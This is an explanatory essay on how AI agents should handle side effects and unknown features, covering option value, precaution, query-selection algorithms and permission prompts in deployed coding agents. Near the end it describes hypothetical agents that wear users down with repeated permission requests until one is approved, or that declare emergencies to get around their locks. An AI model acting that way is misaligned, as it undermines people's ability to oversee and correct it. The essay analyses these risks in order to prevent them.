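Economists call this gain quasi-option value. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and separate work by Claude Henry that year introduced the idea for decisions such as whether to develop wild land. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

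The argument supports caution only if the robot can learn something by waiting. If no label ever arrives, the robot faces the same choice after waiting as before, and it has lost $c$ through the delay. Never turning the valve is worth 0, while turning it at once is worth 1. At these odds, never turning it would be the better choice only if the damage exceeded 15.

This is a problem for features that people could never affect, because their labels may be poor even when they arrive. Suppose Alice's answer is right with probability $q$, whatever the truth is. A robot that follows her answer can expect $3.8q-1.4$, before subtracting the cost of waiting, $c$. At $q=0.8$ this is 1.64, so the robot should wait only if $c$ is below 0.64. If $q$ is below about 0.63, her answer is so unreliable that the robot should turn the valve whatever she says.

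How the information arrives also matters. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", where news about the consequences comes with time whether or not anyone develops the land. That could be true of the valve if a gas engineer is due to visit. But if the only way to find out what the valve does is to turn it, waiting won't help, though a brief trial might. If a short turn lowered the robot's payoff by 0.5 on average and showed what the valve does, the robot would end up with 1.9, so the reasoning that favoured waiting would now favour a trial. For the atmosphere, though, a trial small enough to be safe may be too small to reveal much.

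*Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) revises some of the standard conclusions for cases where development can be partial. A robot that can turn the valve by a few degrees has more options than in the example above, and a rule that only locks or frees the valve ignores them.

Waiting can itself be irreversible. If the valve is rusting, it might seize up before the robot gets its label. If the chance of this is $r$, waiting is worth $2.4(1-r)-c$, which is worse than acting at once when $r$ is above 58%, even if $c$ is zero.

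The information can be about what people will want in future, as well as what the valve does. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) applies the idea to uncertainty about future preferences and finds that this can be a powerful motive for conservation. The argument may therefore work even if Alice has no view about the valve yet, as long as she or somebody else is likely to form one. It works less well if her view would only result from how the robot asked.

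### Whether the present state suits people

A robot that will never get a label might still have a reason to be cautious. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be negative on average because they disturb a status quo that "may reflect human preferences". They suggest giving an agent a prior that random changes are more likely to be bad than good.

This is convincing for Alice's kitchen. She put the knives where she wants them, so moving them at random will probably annoy her. But she didn't choose the weather, the position of the valve or the oxygen level, so these can't reflect her preferences in the same way.

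They might suit her for other reasons. Bodies have adapted to some conditions that nobody chose, such as oxygen in the air. People also make plans around conditions they can't change. The people of a riverside town may not have chosen where the river runs, but they have built their bridges and cellars on the assumption that it will stay there. Moving the river would hurt them even if a different course would have been better to begin with.

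There is also a mathematical reason to expect blind changes to do harm. Suppose Alice's discomfort equals the square of the difference between the outdoor temperature and her preferred one. If it is 3 degrees too cold, her discomfort is 9. A random change of 2 degrees, equally likely to be up or down, leaves it either 1 or 5 degrees too cold, and her average discomfort rises to 13. If the temperature had been perfect, the same change would have raised her discomfort from 0 to 4. The average harm is 4 in both cases, so it doesn't depend on how well the present temperature suits her.

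However, an average doesn't show how many changes are improvements. When the temperature is perfect, every change makes it worse, but when it is 3 degrees too cold, half of these changes make it better. Improvements become rare when many features change together. If a hundred such features are somewhat wrong, and a random disturbance moves them half as far, in total, as they already are from the ideal, the chance that it makes things better overall is less than 1%.

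This supports the argument of Amodei and colleagues for features that people did not shape, but it assumes that each further step away from the ideal does more harm than the last. If every step matters equally, as may be true of the number of mosquitoes carrying malaria, random changes cancel out on average, so there is no presumption against them. A robot's side effects are also not random. If it gains something by using up oxygen, it will lower the level every time, so its changes could be much worse than the average suggests. Its side effects could also do a great deal of good, for example if it happened to kill mosquitoes while draining a pond.

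In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2003) gives a reason to distrust the case for caution. He argues that people tend to believe, mistakenly, that nature is essentially benign and that danger comes mostly from human intervention. They are also loss averse, so a loss feels much worse to them than missing out on an equally large gain. Both biases would make the present state look better than it is.

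His point about nature seems right. Loss aversion is harder to dismiss here, because a fragility label is meant to record what people would mind, and losses do matter more to them than equal gains. A robot can correct Alice if she has the facts about the valve wrong, but it would be odd to correct her for being attached to what she has.

The argument from the status quo is strongest for features that bodies, buildings or plans depend on, whether or not anyone shaped them. It barely applies to a patch of rock that nobody has built on or visited.

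### Jonas on new powers

The philosopher Hans Jonas reached a similar conclusion from the history of ethics. *Technology and Responsibility* (1972) argues that earlier moral systems all assumed that the human condition was fixed and that people could affect only a small part of the world. People ploughed the land and fished the sea without believing they could permanently harm either, so they had no reason to ask what they owed to nature.

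Modern technology removed that excuse. Jonas argues that people are now responsible for the whole biosphere "because of our power over it". He observes that moral rules appear where people already have a power and a habit of using it, and that a commandment against killing exists because people can kill and sometimes want to. If he is right, the absence of a rule about some part of nature may show only that nobody could damage it before. A robot that inferred human values from moral codes would then find the same gap as one that inferred them from behaviour.

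Jonas's discussion of death shows how large the gap in human experience can be. When people couldn't change the maximum human lifespan, they lamented it or dreamed of escaping it, but hardly anyone had to decide how long a life ought to be. If biology made the limit adjustable, they would have to decide. Jonas points out that if people stopped dying, they would also have to stop having children, leaving a world without youth or newcomers. He doesn't reach a verdict, but the example suggests that people who have never had to make a choice can still find reasons to object to one of the options.

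Jonas also argues that our power to act now exceeds our ability to foresee the results, and he treats this ignorance as a reason for restraint. A section heading in his later book, *The Imperative of Responsibility*, gives the bad prognosis priority over the good one. Bertrand Guillaume (2019) explains in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution* that lawmakers who take precautions expect to adjust them as science advances, whereas Jonas thought the uncertainty would never go away. His case for caution therefore avoids the problem that defeats the argument from option value, which depends on a label arriving.

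The drawback of heeding only the worse forecast is that probability stops being decisive. As Guillaume notes, the mere possibility of the worst outcome is enough. This rule gives no answer when doing nothing could also end in catastrophe, for instance if a machine's untested intervention in the atmosphere were the only defence against a runaway change in the climate. Anyone following it would then have to compare two catastrophic forecasts, and would need probabilities again.

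The argument also covers less than it appears to. Jonas wants people to act so that genuine human life can continue, but he is addressing public policy, not private conduct. His argument might justify locking the oxygen level so that an industrial system can't change it, but not locking Alice's valve against a household robot, unless the decision is about millions of such robots. Its foundations are also insecure. Guillaume thinks Jonas never quite established the rational metaphysics he needed, and Jonas admits to getting stuck when he asks what the new norms could rest on. Still, one can accept that new powers bring new duties without accepting his metaphysics or his rule about forecasts.

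### The victims of inaction

Keeping a valve locked can hurt people, for example when gas is leaking and the robot could shut it off, but the valve has no label. If each hour of delay does 5 units of harm on average, the harm from waiting passes 1.4 units after about 17 minutes. On the earlier figures, the robot should wait only if an answer will come sooner than that.

Sunstein bases his main objection to the precautionary principle on cases like this. He does not object to weak versions, such as the Rio Declaration of 1992, which holds only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Declaration of 1998 is stronger and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. Sunstein argues that a strong version forbids every option, because regulation and inaction also create risks.

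A planner that locks the position of a moving toy train is stuck in the same way, unless its designers count only the changes that the robot causes. Under that rule, inaction is always allowed and the instructions are clear, but only because harm to people from inaction no longer counts.

Replying from the environmental side, the Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* argues that precaution doesn't require anyone to ignore the risks of the alternatives. That reading is sensible, but if the robot has to weigh the danger of turning the valve against the danger of leaving it, it can no longer choose between them by defaulting to caution.

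Sunstein would prefer to weigh all the risks openly, and the abstract of *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making* (2005) recommends balancing costs against benefits. This works well when somebody can estimate the costs. Alice's robot has no such estimate for the valve, and if it used RLSP's weight of zero instead, the balancing would not protect the valve at all.

### How finely to divide the world

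Every action changes many small things. When the robot crosses the kitchen, it moves the air, wears down the floor and rearranges the dust. If each of these counts as an unknown feature, a robot that locks all unknown features can't move. If none of them does, the lock protects nothing. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, which can count as unchanging or constantly changing depending on how its state is described.

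Probabilities alone don't solve this. Suppose the robot gives a carpet a 20% chance of being precious, and dirtying it would be a loss of 10 if it is. The expected loss from dirtying it is 2. Now suppose the designers describe the same carpet as a hundred squares and give each the same probability and loss. The expected loss from dirtying the whole carpet rises to 200, even though the carpet hasn't changed. If the robot also treats the squares as independent, it will be practically certain that at least one is precious.

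The designers could keep the totals the same by dividing the loss among the squares and making their labels rise and fall together, but they would have to know that the squares belong to one carpet and that people care about carpets as wholes. They know this kind of thing about household objects. Nobody has had much reason to decide which parts of something like the chemistry of the deep ocean matter separately, so a cautious default uses whatever divisions were convenient for the scientists who measured it.

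### When nothing can be learned

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proves a more general limit. He measures how much of the attainable value a policy loses. Let $V^*_R$ be the most that any policy could get under reward $R$, $V^{\min}_R$ the least, and $V^\pi_R$ what policy $\pi$ gets. The proportional regret is

$$\frac{V^*_R-V^\pi_R}{V^*_R-V^{\min}_R},$$

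which is 0 for the best policy and 1 for the worst. If we reverse the reward, so that everything good becomes equally bad, the best and worst policies swap places, and a regret of $x$ becomes $1-x$. One of those two numbers must be at least ½. So if the true reward might be $R$ or its reverse, and the agent has no way to learn which, no policy can guarantee more than half of the attainable value in the worst case.

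RLSP's prior, which is centred on zero, allows for Alice wanting the valve turned and for her wanting it left alone. If the robot leaves the valve alone and she wanted it turned, its regret on that choice is 1, the worst possible. Deciding by coin toss would limit its expected regret to ½ whatever she wants, so caution does worse than chance in the worst case.

Few people would want a robot to decide by coin toss whether to turn a gas valve, and there are good reasons to resist the conclusion. First, the measure of regret ignores the size of the stakes. In the numerical example, leaving a harmless valve alone wastes 3 and turning a precious one loses 7, but both count as a regret of 1. A robot that minimized its worst absolute loss would turn the valve with a probability of 30%, not 50%. Second, the theorem requires the reversed reward to be a real possibility. If we think hardly anyone would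 welcome a gas explosion as much as other people dread it, we can give that reward a very low probability or leave it out. Doing so relies again on the argument from the status quo, and the theorem shows how much the case for caution depends on that argument.

The more practical escape is to learn something. Turner considers a supervisor who can replace the agent's policy with any other after $t$ steps. If the agent can always get back to its starting state within $k$ further steps, its worst-case regret is at most

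$$1-\gamma^{t+k},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma=0.99$, ten steps in all give a limit of about 10%, and the limit stays below a half up to 68 steps. This requires the agent to accept correction, which Turner calls an optimistic assumption.

If an agent must make an irreversible choice at the start, correction may come too late. In one of Turner's small environments, every first move is the worst choice under some possible reward. One move still leaves more options open, and Turner takes the example as a reason to stop judging agents only by their worst case.

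### Between locking everything and locking nothing

Turner's bound and the argument from option value both support a rule that blocks only irreversible changes. If the robot can undo a change quickly, it can act now and accept correction later. The robot can follow this rule without any information about what people want. But the rule is too strict about disturbing dust, which nobody can put back exactly as it was, and too lenient about leaving a neighbour without heating for an hour.

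A designer could instead lock any change whose expected loss exceeds a threshold. This leaves the dust unlocked and still protects the neighbour, provided that the robot can estimate the loss reasonably well. The designer would also need to limit the total expected loss, since a thousand actions that each fall just below the threshold may add up to a disaster. Amodei and colleagues mention giving an agent a limited "budget" of impact, which would serve this purpose.

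The default could also depend on the type of feature. The designers might lock whatever people's bodies, buildings or plans depend on, and leave the rest free. The rules give different results in some simple cases, if we set the threshold at 1 and put the expected loss from an hour without gas at 2:

| Change | Lock all unknown features | Lock irreversible changes | Lock above the threshold | Lock what people depend on |
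|---|---|---|---|---|
| disturbing dust behind the panel | locked | locked, if taken literally | free | free |
| shutting off the gas for an hour | locked | free | locked | locked |
| shutting off the gas during a leak | locked | free | locked | locked |
| wiping out a human parasite | locked | locked | depends on the estimate | free |
| using up the oxygen in the air | locked | locked | locked | locked |

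All four rules protect the oxygen, so the choice between them matters mostly for smaller things. The leak exposes a fault in three of them, which are based only on the harm from acting. Comparing that harm with the harm from waiting would fix the threshold rule. An exception for emergencies might fix the other two, but a robot that can declare an emergency can get around its locks.

Locking by type seems the most promising for features that people could never affect, because a robot can often find out what depends on a feature without knowing how anyone feels about it. For example, a map of the gas network would show that the valve supplies the whole street. But the classification will contain mistakes, and people can also care about losing things they have no practical need for, such as a canyon they will never visit. A useful second test in these cases is whether the effect is irreversible,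 since nobody could later correct the mistake.

None of these rules justifies keeping a lock permanently. In the first example, a robot that waited for a label could expect up to 2.4, and one that turned the valve immediately could expect 1. A robot that locked the valve and never asked about it would get 0.

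## Asking again as the agent's reach grows

The labels that Alice's robot collected before it got its long arm describe a robot without an arm. Some of them may now be wrong, and the gas valve may have no label at all, so the robot has to go back to her. This re-elicitation can run as a loop:

1. The robot detects that its available actions have changed.
2. It recomputes the relevant features, the unknown ones that some best plan would now change.
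3. It chooses which of them to ask about.
4. It updates its labels with the answers.
5. It plans with the new labels and acts.

It is easy to tell that a robot's reach has grown when somebody bolts on an arm. But its reach can also grow while the robot stays the same, for example if a gas fitter leaves the panel open. Reach can also grow when a manufacturer sells a million robots, because an effect too small to notice in one kitchen adds up across a country. A robot that waits for an upgrade before asking again would miss both kinds of growth.

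Recomputing the relevant features doesn't help with anything the robot's model leaves out, and it doesn't update old labels. Zhang and colleagues' robot searches for relevant features only among the unknown ones, so once Alice has labelled the kitchen door free to change, the robot never reconsiders it. But when the robot can also open the front door, leaving the kitchen door open may let the cat out. The designers would need to reset some old labels to unknown. If they reset all of them, Alice has to answer everything again after every upgrade. A narrower rule would reset a label only when the new actions change what could follow from altering that feature, but the robot can apply this rule to the kitchen door only if its model includes the cat.

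Even with correct labels, the robot may do damage when it acts, because its new motors may push harder than its model predicts.

### Choosing the most useful question

People tire of questions, so Zhang and colleagues let their robot query the user only once, about at most $k$ features. The robot already has a safe plan and uses the query to look for a better one. It chooses the query by minimax regret. For each possible query, it assumes an adversary picks which features are free to change so that the query does as badly as possible compared with another of the same size. It then asks the query with the smallest worst-case shortfall.

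Write $\Phi(\pi)$ for the unknown features that plan $\pi$ changes, and $\mathcal A(\Phi)$ for the plans the robot may use once it knows that the features in $\Phi$ are free. The largest regret for a query $\Phi_q$ is

$$\max_{\pi'}\Big(V^{\pi'}-\max_{\pi\in\mathcal A(\Phi_q\cap\Phi(\pi'))}V^{\pi}\Big),$$

where $\pi'$ ranges over the dominating policies that change at most $k$ unknown features. The adversary frees exactly what $\pi'$ needs, and the robot can use only the part it asked about.

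The earlier routes to the switch take 8 steps across the carpet, 10 by moving $b_1$ and opening $d_2$, 12 by moving $b_2$ and opening $d_2$, and 14 by opening $d_2$ alone. We now add a 20-step detour that changes nothing.

| Query | Worst case for this query | Steps lost |
|---|---|---|
| carpet | only $d_2$ is free | 6 |
| $d_2$ | only the carpet is free | 12 |
| carpet and $d_2$ | only $b_1$ and $d_2$ are free | 4 |
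| carpet and $b_1$ | only $b_1$ and $d_2$ are free | 10 |

If the robot can ask only one question, it should ask about the carpet. A second question should be about $d_2$, because neither box is any use while the door is shut.

Zhang and colleagues tested their algorithm on 1,500 random layouts of a 6 × 6 grid with ten carpets. It always found a query as good as the best from an exhaustive search, and it scaled much better to larger queries. A greedy method, which builds a query by repeatedly adding the features that look most useful, did about as well when $k$ was small but fell behind as $k$ grew. The algorithm's advantage over the other methods was largest with four questions and all ten carpets relevant. Even a random choice of query was good enough when the robot could ask about nearly everything.

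The two methods also differ when Alice may allow the robot to open a door on condition that it closes the door again. Under the greedy method, the robot uses both its questions to ask whether $d_2$ is locked and whether it could open $d_2$ and close it later. Under the minimax-regret method, it asks about $d_2$ once and uses the other question to ask about the carpet, because closing a door takes only one extra step.

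With its long arm, the robot can reach the switch in 6 steps by turning the valve, in 8 by crossing the carpet, or in 9 without changing anything. Asking about the valve leaves a worst-case loss of 1 step, and asking about the carpet leaves a loss of 3, so the robot will use its one question on the valve. That is sensible if Alice's answer is sound. But the criterion doesn't account for how likely she is to be wrong, and here it selects the feature she knows least about.

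*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) used minimax regret to elicit numerical rewards. Each yes-or-no question was about whether the reward for an action in a given state is at least some amount. In one test, the task was to divide computing resources between two servers, with 900 combinations of state and action. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, and on average the questions covered only about 12% of the combinations.

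This is efficient, but the program skipped the other 88% because they didn't matter under the existing dynamics. New actions change the dynamics, so answers that were enough before an upgrade may not be enough after it. The designers should keep a record of what the program skipped, or they may later mistake a missing answer for a lack of concern.

### Finding any safe plan

In the gridworld without the detour, the robot starts with no safe plan. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) look for the order of questions that lets an agent find a safe plan, or prove that none exists, with the fewest questions on average.

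Suppose every route to the switch goes through a door, after which the robot must either cross a rug or move a box. The robot thinks the door has a 50% chance of being free, and the rug and the box 60% each. If it asks about the door first, half the time it learns that no route is safe and can stop. Otherwise it asks about the rug, and it needs to ask about the box only if the rug is locked. The average is

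$$1+0.5\,(1+0.4)=1.7.$$

A simple heuristic picks the route most likely to be safe and asks about its most promising feature, which here is the rug or the box. Say it starts with the rug. If the rug is free, the door settles the matter, for two questions in all. If the rug is locked, the robot asks about the box, and if the box is free it still has to ask about the door. The average rises to

$$0.6\times2+0.4\,(0.4\times2+0.6\times3)=2.24.$$

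The method in the 2020 paper avoids this by scoring each feature on its progress towards both possible conclusions. No plan is safe once every route contains a locked feature. A minimal blockade is a set of features that would stop every route if they were all locked, but not if any one of them were free. Some plan is safe once every minimal blockade contains a free feature. The minimal blockades here are the door alone, and the rug together with the box. A free door breaks one of the two blockades and a locked door stops both routes, so the door scores $0.5\times\tfrac12+0.5\times1=0.75$. The rug scores only $0.6\times\tfrac12+0.4\times\tfrac12=0.5$, so the robot starts with the door.

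This score can lead to a poor choice of question when a safe plan is unlikely. If the door has a 90% chance of being free and the rug and the box only 10% each, the robot still asks about the door first and needs 2.71 questions on average. A second score, which takes longer to compute, also estimates how likely it is that any safe plan exists. Using it, the robot asks about the rug first and needs 2.09 questions on average. In tests on 6 × 6 grids with up to 14 carpets, both scores came close to the fewest questions possible, whereas computing the best order took about 41 seconds per question with 14 carpets.

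The robot needs a probability for every feature, and its probability for the valve would be little more than a guess. A bad guess makes the robot ask more questions than necessary, but it doesn't make the robot less safe, because it still acts only on explicit permission.

### When the robot's model is wrong

Both querying methods assume that the robot knows what its actions do and that people understand the features it asks about. If the robot's model shows the arm opening a shortcut but not shutting off the gas, the valve never becomes relevant and the robot never asks. If the robot asks whether it may change "regulator 3", Alice may say yes without knowing what that is, and the robot will treat her answer the same way it treats her answer about the carpet.

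The methods also assume that the labels are independent. If Alice minds an open kitchen door only when the front door is open too, a separate yes for each door doesn't give the robot permission to open both. But dependence sometimes helps. If the robot knows that all the boxes have the same label, it needs to ask about only one.

In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) start with robots whose models leave out side effects. One robot pushes a box across a room as fast as it can, and its model doesn't include rugs getting dirty. The robot learns from people's feedback to predict a penalty for each action, then plans again. The designers also limit how much task performance it may give up to avoid side effects, since a user might prefer a little dirt to a delivery that takes ten times as long.

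They simulated several kinds of feedback. Corrections, where a person watches the robot and stops it when it does something wrong, needed the fewest samples. Asking people to approve or reject 500 randomly chosen actions also reduced side effects a lot, as long as they rejected actions with mild side effects as well as severe ones. Demonstrations didn't always help, even in larger numbers, because the robot learned nothing about situations the demonstrations didn't include.

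All of this requires a person who recognizes the side effect, and corrections require someone to watch the robot constantly. Saisubramanian and colleagues consider only side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic, and their method for learning from feedback covers only those that appear immediately. This includes a dirty rug but not a slow gas leak.

Their other proposal is to change the environment instead of the robot. Alice could roll up the rug. She could also padlock the valve, which would put it back out of the robot's reach even if the robot's model doesn't include it.

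### Learning over many tasks

A robot that keeps working for the same person could learn a little from every objection. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide the reward in each task into a part the robot knows, which is specific to the task, such as a reward for parking a car, and a part it has to learn, which stays the same across tasks, such as courtesy to other drivers. In each task, the robot proposes a way of acting. If the proposal earns less than the best possible reward by more than a tolerance $\epsilon$, the person objects and shows the robot what to do.

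The robot keeps every set of weights that still fits the evidence inside an ellipsoid and acts as though the centre were correct. Each objection rules out everything on one side of a cut through the centre, and the robot draws a new, smaller ellipsoid round what is left. With $d$ weights, each between −1 and 1, Amin and colleagues prove that the number of mistakes can't exceed

$$2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\epsilon},$$

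whatever tasks come up and in whatever order. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid making a number of mistakes proportional to $d\ln(1/\epsilon)$ in the worst case.

With ten weights and a tolerance of 0.1, the upper bound is about 1,065 mistakes. Adding a weight for the valve raises it to about 1,290. A real robot might make far fewer mistakes, but the bound doesn't measure how bad each one is. We might accept a thousand badly parked cars to get a good driver, but even one mistake with the valve could be too many.

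The person must also notice each mistake. Amin and colleagues argue that a bad action the person doesn't recognize as bad arguably shouldn't count as a mistake. That seems fair for a discourteous turn, but much less so for harm that takes years to appear. The person must then demonstrate a better action. Alice can tell the robot that it shouldn't have turned the valve, but without an arm like the robot's she can't show it how to use one well. In a more practical version of the method, she starts her demonstration from the exact state where the robot went wrong, which is impossible if nobody can restore that state.

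If the robot can choose its own tasks, the number of demonstrations it needs no longer depends on the number of states. The robot raises or lowers the task's reward for being in a given state and watches when the person's choice changes, which halves the range of possible weights each time. But Amin and colleagues show that if the environment is fixed and no action alters some feature, the robot may never learn that feature's weight, however it varies the task reward. The robot faces this problem when the demonstrator can't reach the valve.

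Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who proved that optimizing an objective with omitted attributes can do unlimited damage, also consider replacing the objective at regular intervals. Every $\delta$ units of time, a person looks at what the robot has done and gives it a new objective, leaves the old one in place, or switches the robot off. Without further assumptions, the best way to guard against the worst case is to switch the robot off at once, because it might destroy a huge amount of something valuable for a tiny gain in its objective.

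They get a better result for an efficient robot, which gives up one attribute only to get more of another. Define the sensitivity of attribute $i$ as

$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i},$$

roughly the benefit to people per unit of resources spent on that attribute. If the objective contains the attributes with the highest sensitivity, and the robot stays close enough to where it started, every gain in the objective is also a gain for people. The person then updates the list and repeats the process.

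Neth's example with two goods shows that people need to check a faster robot more often. Suppose the robot starts at $x=2$ and $y=4$, where people's utility is 6, and it raises $x$ by 0.1 a day at the expense of $y$. Utility peaks after about 13 days, when the two goods are equal, and is back to 6 after 20 days. A person who checks once a week can change the objective in time. If an upgrade makes the robot ten times faster, utility peaks after about a day and a third, and a weekly check comes much too late. So an upgrade can require more frequent checks even if it adds no new actions.

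The person also has to know which attributes are currently most sensitive, including ones the robot has only just become able to affect. The robot must leave people able to change its objective, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe as key to their solution.

### Asking before irreversible steps

Learning from objections doesn't help if the first mistake is permanent. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* considers an agent that can ask a mentor what to do before it acts. Its first theorem shows that, in the worst case, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could have avoided one with certainty.

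The prospects are better if the mentor's way of acting belongs to a class that an ordinary learner could master when mistakes aren't permanent. The agent's total added risk of catastrophe and the share of steps on which it asks the mentor can then both fall towards zero as the number of steps grows. Most learning theory guarantees only that the average loss per step becomes small, which allows any number of disasters if they become rare enough.

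To ask rarely, the agent must apply an answer to situations it hasn't asked about. Let $\mu(x,a)$ be the probability of avoiding catastrophe after action $a$ in situation $x$, and let $m(x)$ be what the mentor would do there. The assumption, which the paper calls local generalization, is that

$$\big|\mu(x,m(x))-\mu(x,m(x'))\big|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

for some constant $L$. Using advice from a similar situation $x'$ is therefore almost as safe as getting new advice. The agent of Plaut and colleagues relies on the same assumption whenever it follows an ordinary learning algorithm instead of asking.

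Small differences can still add up. If $L=0.1$ and each borrowed answer comes from a distance of 0.05, borrowing adds at most 0.5 percentage points to the risk at each step. Over a hundred steps, an agent with a perfect mentor could have a 39% chance of catastrophe. To keep the total risk low, the agent has to borrow from closer situations as time goes on, or keep asking the mentor.

How the robot measures similarity is especially important after an upgrade. Suppose its description of a situation includes the kitchen but not its own body. If the robot gets stronger motors overnight, the kitchen will look identical the next day, and the robot will reuse its old answers. If the mentor once told it to pull a stiff drawer, it may now pull the drawer off its rails. The assumption has failed, because the same advice has a different result in what looks like the same situation. If the description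 includes the motors, the upgraded robot's situation will differ from every one it has asked about, and it will start asking again. Designers could therefore get much of the effect of the re-elicitation loop by including the robot's own abilities in the comparison and giving them enough weight.

### The ozone layer

People have had to relabel a feature after their own reach grew. Around 1930, manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators because the gases were not flammable or poisonous, unlike the ammonia and sulphur dioxide they replaced. CFCs hardly react with anything, so they seemed to have no side effects. In 1973, James Lovelock, who had detected them in the air over the Atlantic, wrote that they posed no conceivable hazard.

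In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that this stability was a danger. CFCs last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart, releasing chlorine that destroys ozone. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, but other uses continued. In 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen sharply. In 1987, governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which first limited CFCs and later phased them out.

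Before the 1930s, nobody could have shown by their behaviour whether they cared about the ozone layer. It took 44 years to discover that humans could affect it. Once people knew that losing it would cause more skin cancer, they easily decided that they minded, and much of the argument afterwards was about the chemistry and the cost of replacing CFCs. Alice's valve might be similar, in that she may take a long time to find out what it does but then decide quickly how she feels about it.

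A cautious default would not have solved the problem in 1930. Nobody had listed the ozone layer as a feature, so there was nothing to lock, and banning all new refrigerants would have kept people living with the poisonous ones. Measuring where the gases went was more useful. Lovelock drew the wrong conclusion from his measurements, but they led Rowland to ask what eventually happened to CFCs. An agent could likewise keep checking how far its effects travel, without waiting for somebody to suspect harm. But some CFCs stay in the air for about a century, so labeling the ozone layer as fragile later can't undo everything.

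### Permission requests in deployed agents

Software agents go through a crude version of the loop when somebody connects them to a new tool. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for these connections, lets a server notify an application that its list of tools has changed. Under the 2025 versions of the standard, developers can also mark whether a tool only reads data and whether it may destroy any. By default, an unmarked tool is treated as able to make destructive changes. A person should always be able to refuse a tool call, and applications should not rely on marks from servers they have no reason to trust.

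Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks by default before it edits a file or runs a command. In *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), Anthropic warned of "approval fatigue", where users stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic also reported that confining the agent to a sandbox, with limited access to files and the network, cut permission requests by 84% in internal use. Like the padlock on the valve, the sandbox limits what the agent can reach, so it has less to ask about.

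Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, which suggests that some had switched from approving each step to watching the work as a whole. That may be sensible, since Saisubramanian and colleagues note that people may struggle to judge single actions that don't convey the agent's overall behaviour.

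A 93% approval rate limits what we can infer from an approval, though it doesn't prove that users are careless. A careful user would also approve 93% of requests if 93% were harmless. But suppose 5% of requests are harmful, and a user refuses every harmful request they read but approves everything they don't read. If they read one request in five, about 4% of the requests they approve are still harmful. Requiring their approval reduces the risk by only a fifth, although the log records their consent for every action.

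Developers could test how closely people read requests by mixing in a few that nobody should approve and measuring how many users refuse them. They would have to make sure that approving one did nothing, and users who discovered the practice might still trust the system less.

### Late questions and steered answers

Asking people again comes too late when the robot can't tell beforehand that an action will affect anything new. It could then start with small, reversible uses of a new ability while somebody watches for unexpected effects. Waiting for an answer before an irreversible step is also worthwhile, but only if the robot recognizes that the step is irreversible.

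The robot can also influence the result by choosing when and what to ask. Suppose Alice doesn't want the valve turned but has a 5% chance of saying yes by mistake whenever the robot asks. If it asks twenty times, and her mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one yes is 64%. Once she says yes, the robot has permission and no reason to ask again. A program that treats every refusal as provisional and every approval as final will have this effect even if the robot doesn't intend to wear her down.

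The querying methods can have the same bias if designers simply rerun them after each upgrade. They look for features that the robot would gain from changing and never have it ask whether Alice wants to withdraw a permission, so the set of free features could only grow over many upgrades. To prevent this, a refusal should stand until the robot's reach or the known facts change, and a permission should lapse when they do. Someone other than the robot should also write the questions, especially if the robot's reward depends on the answers. All this would take more of Alice's time, even after upgrades that changed nothing she cares about.
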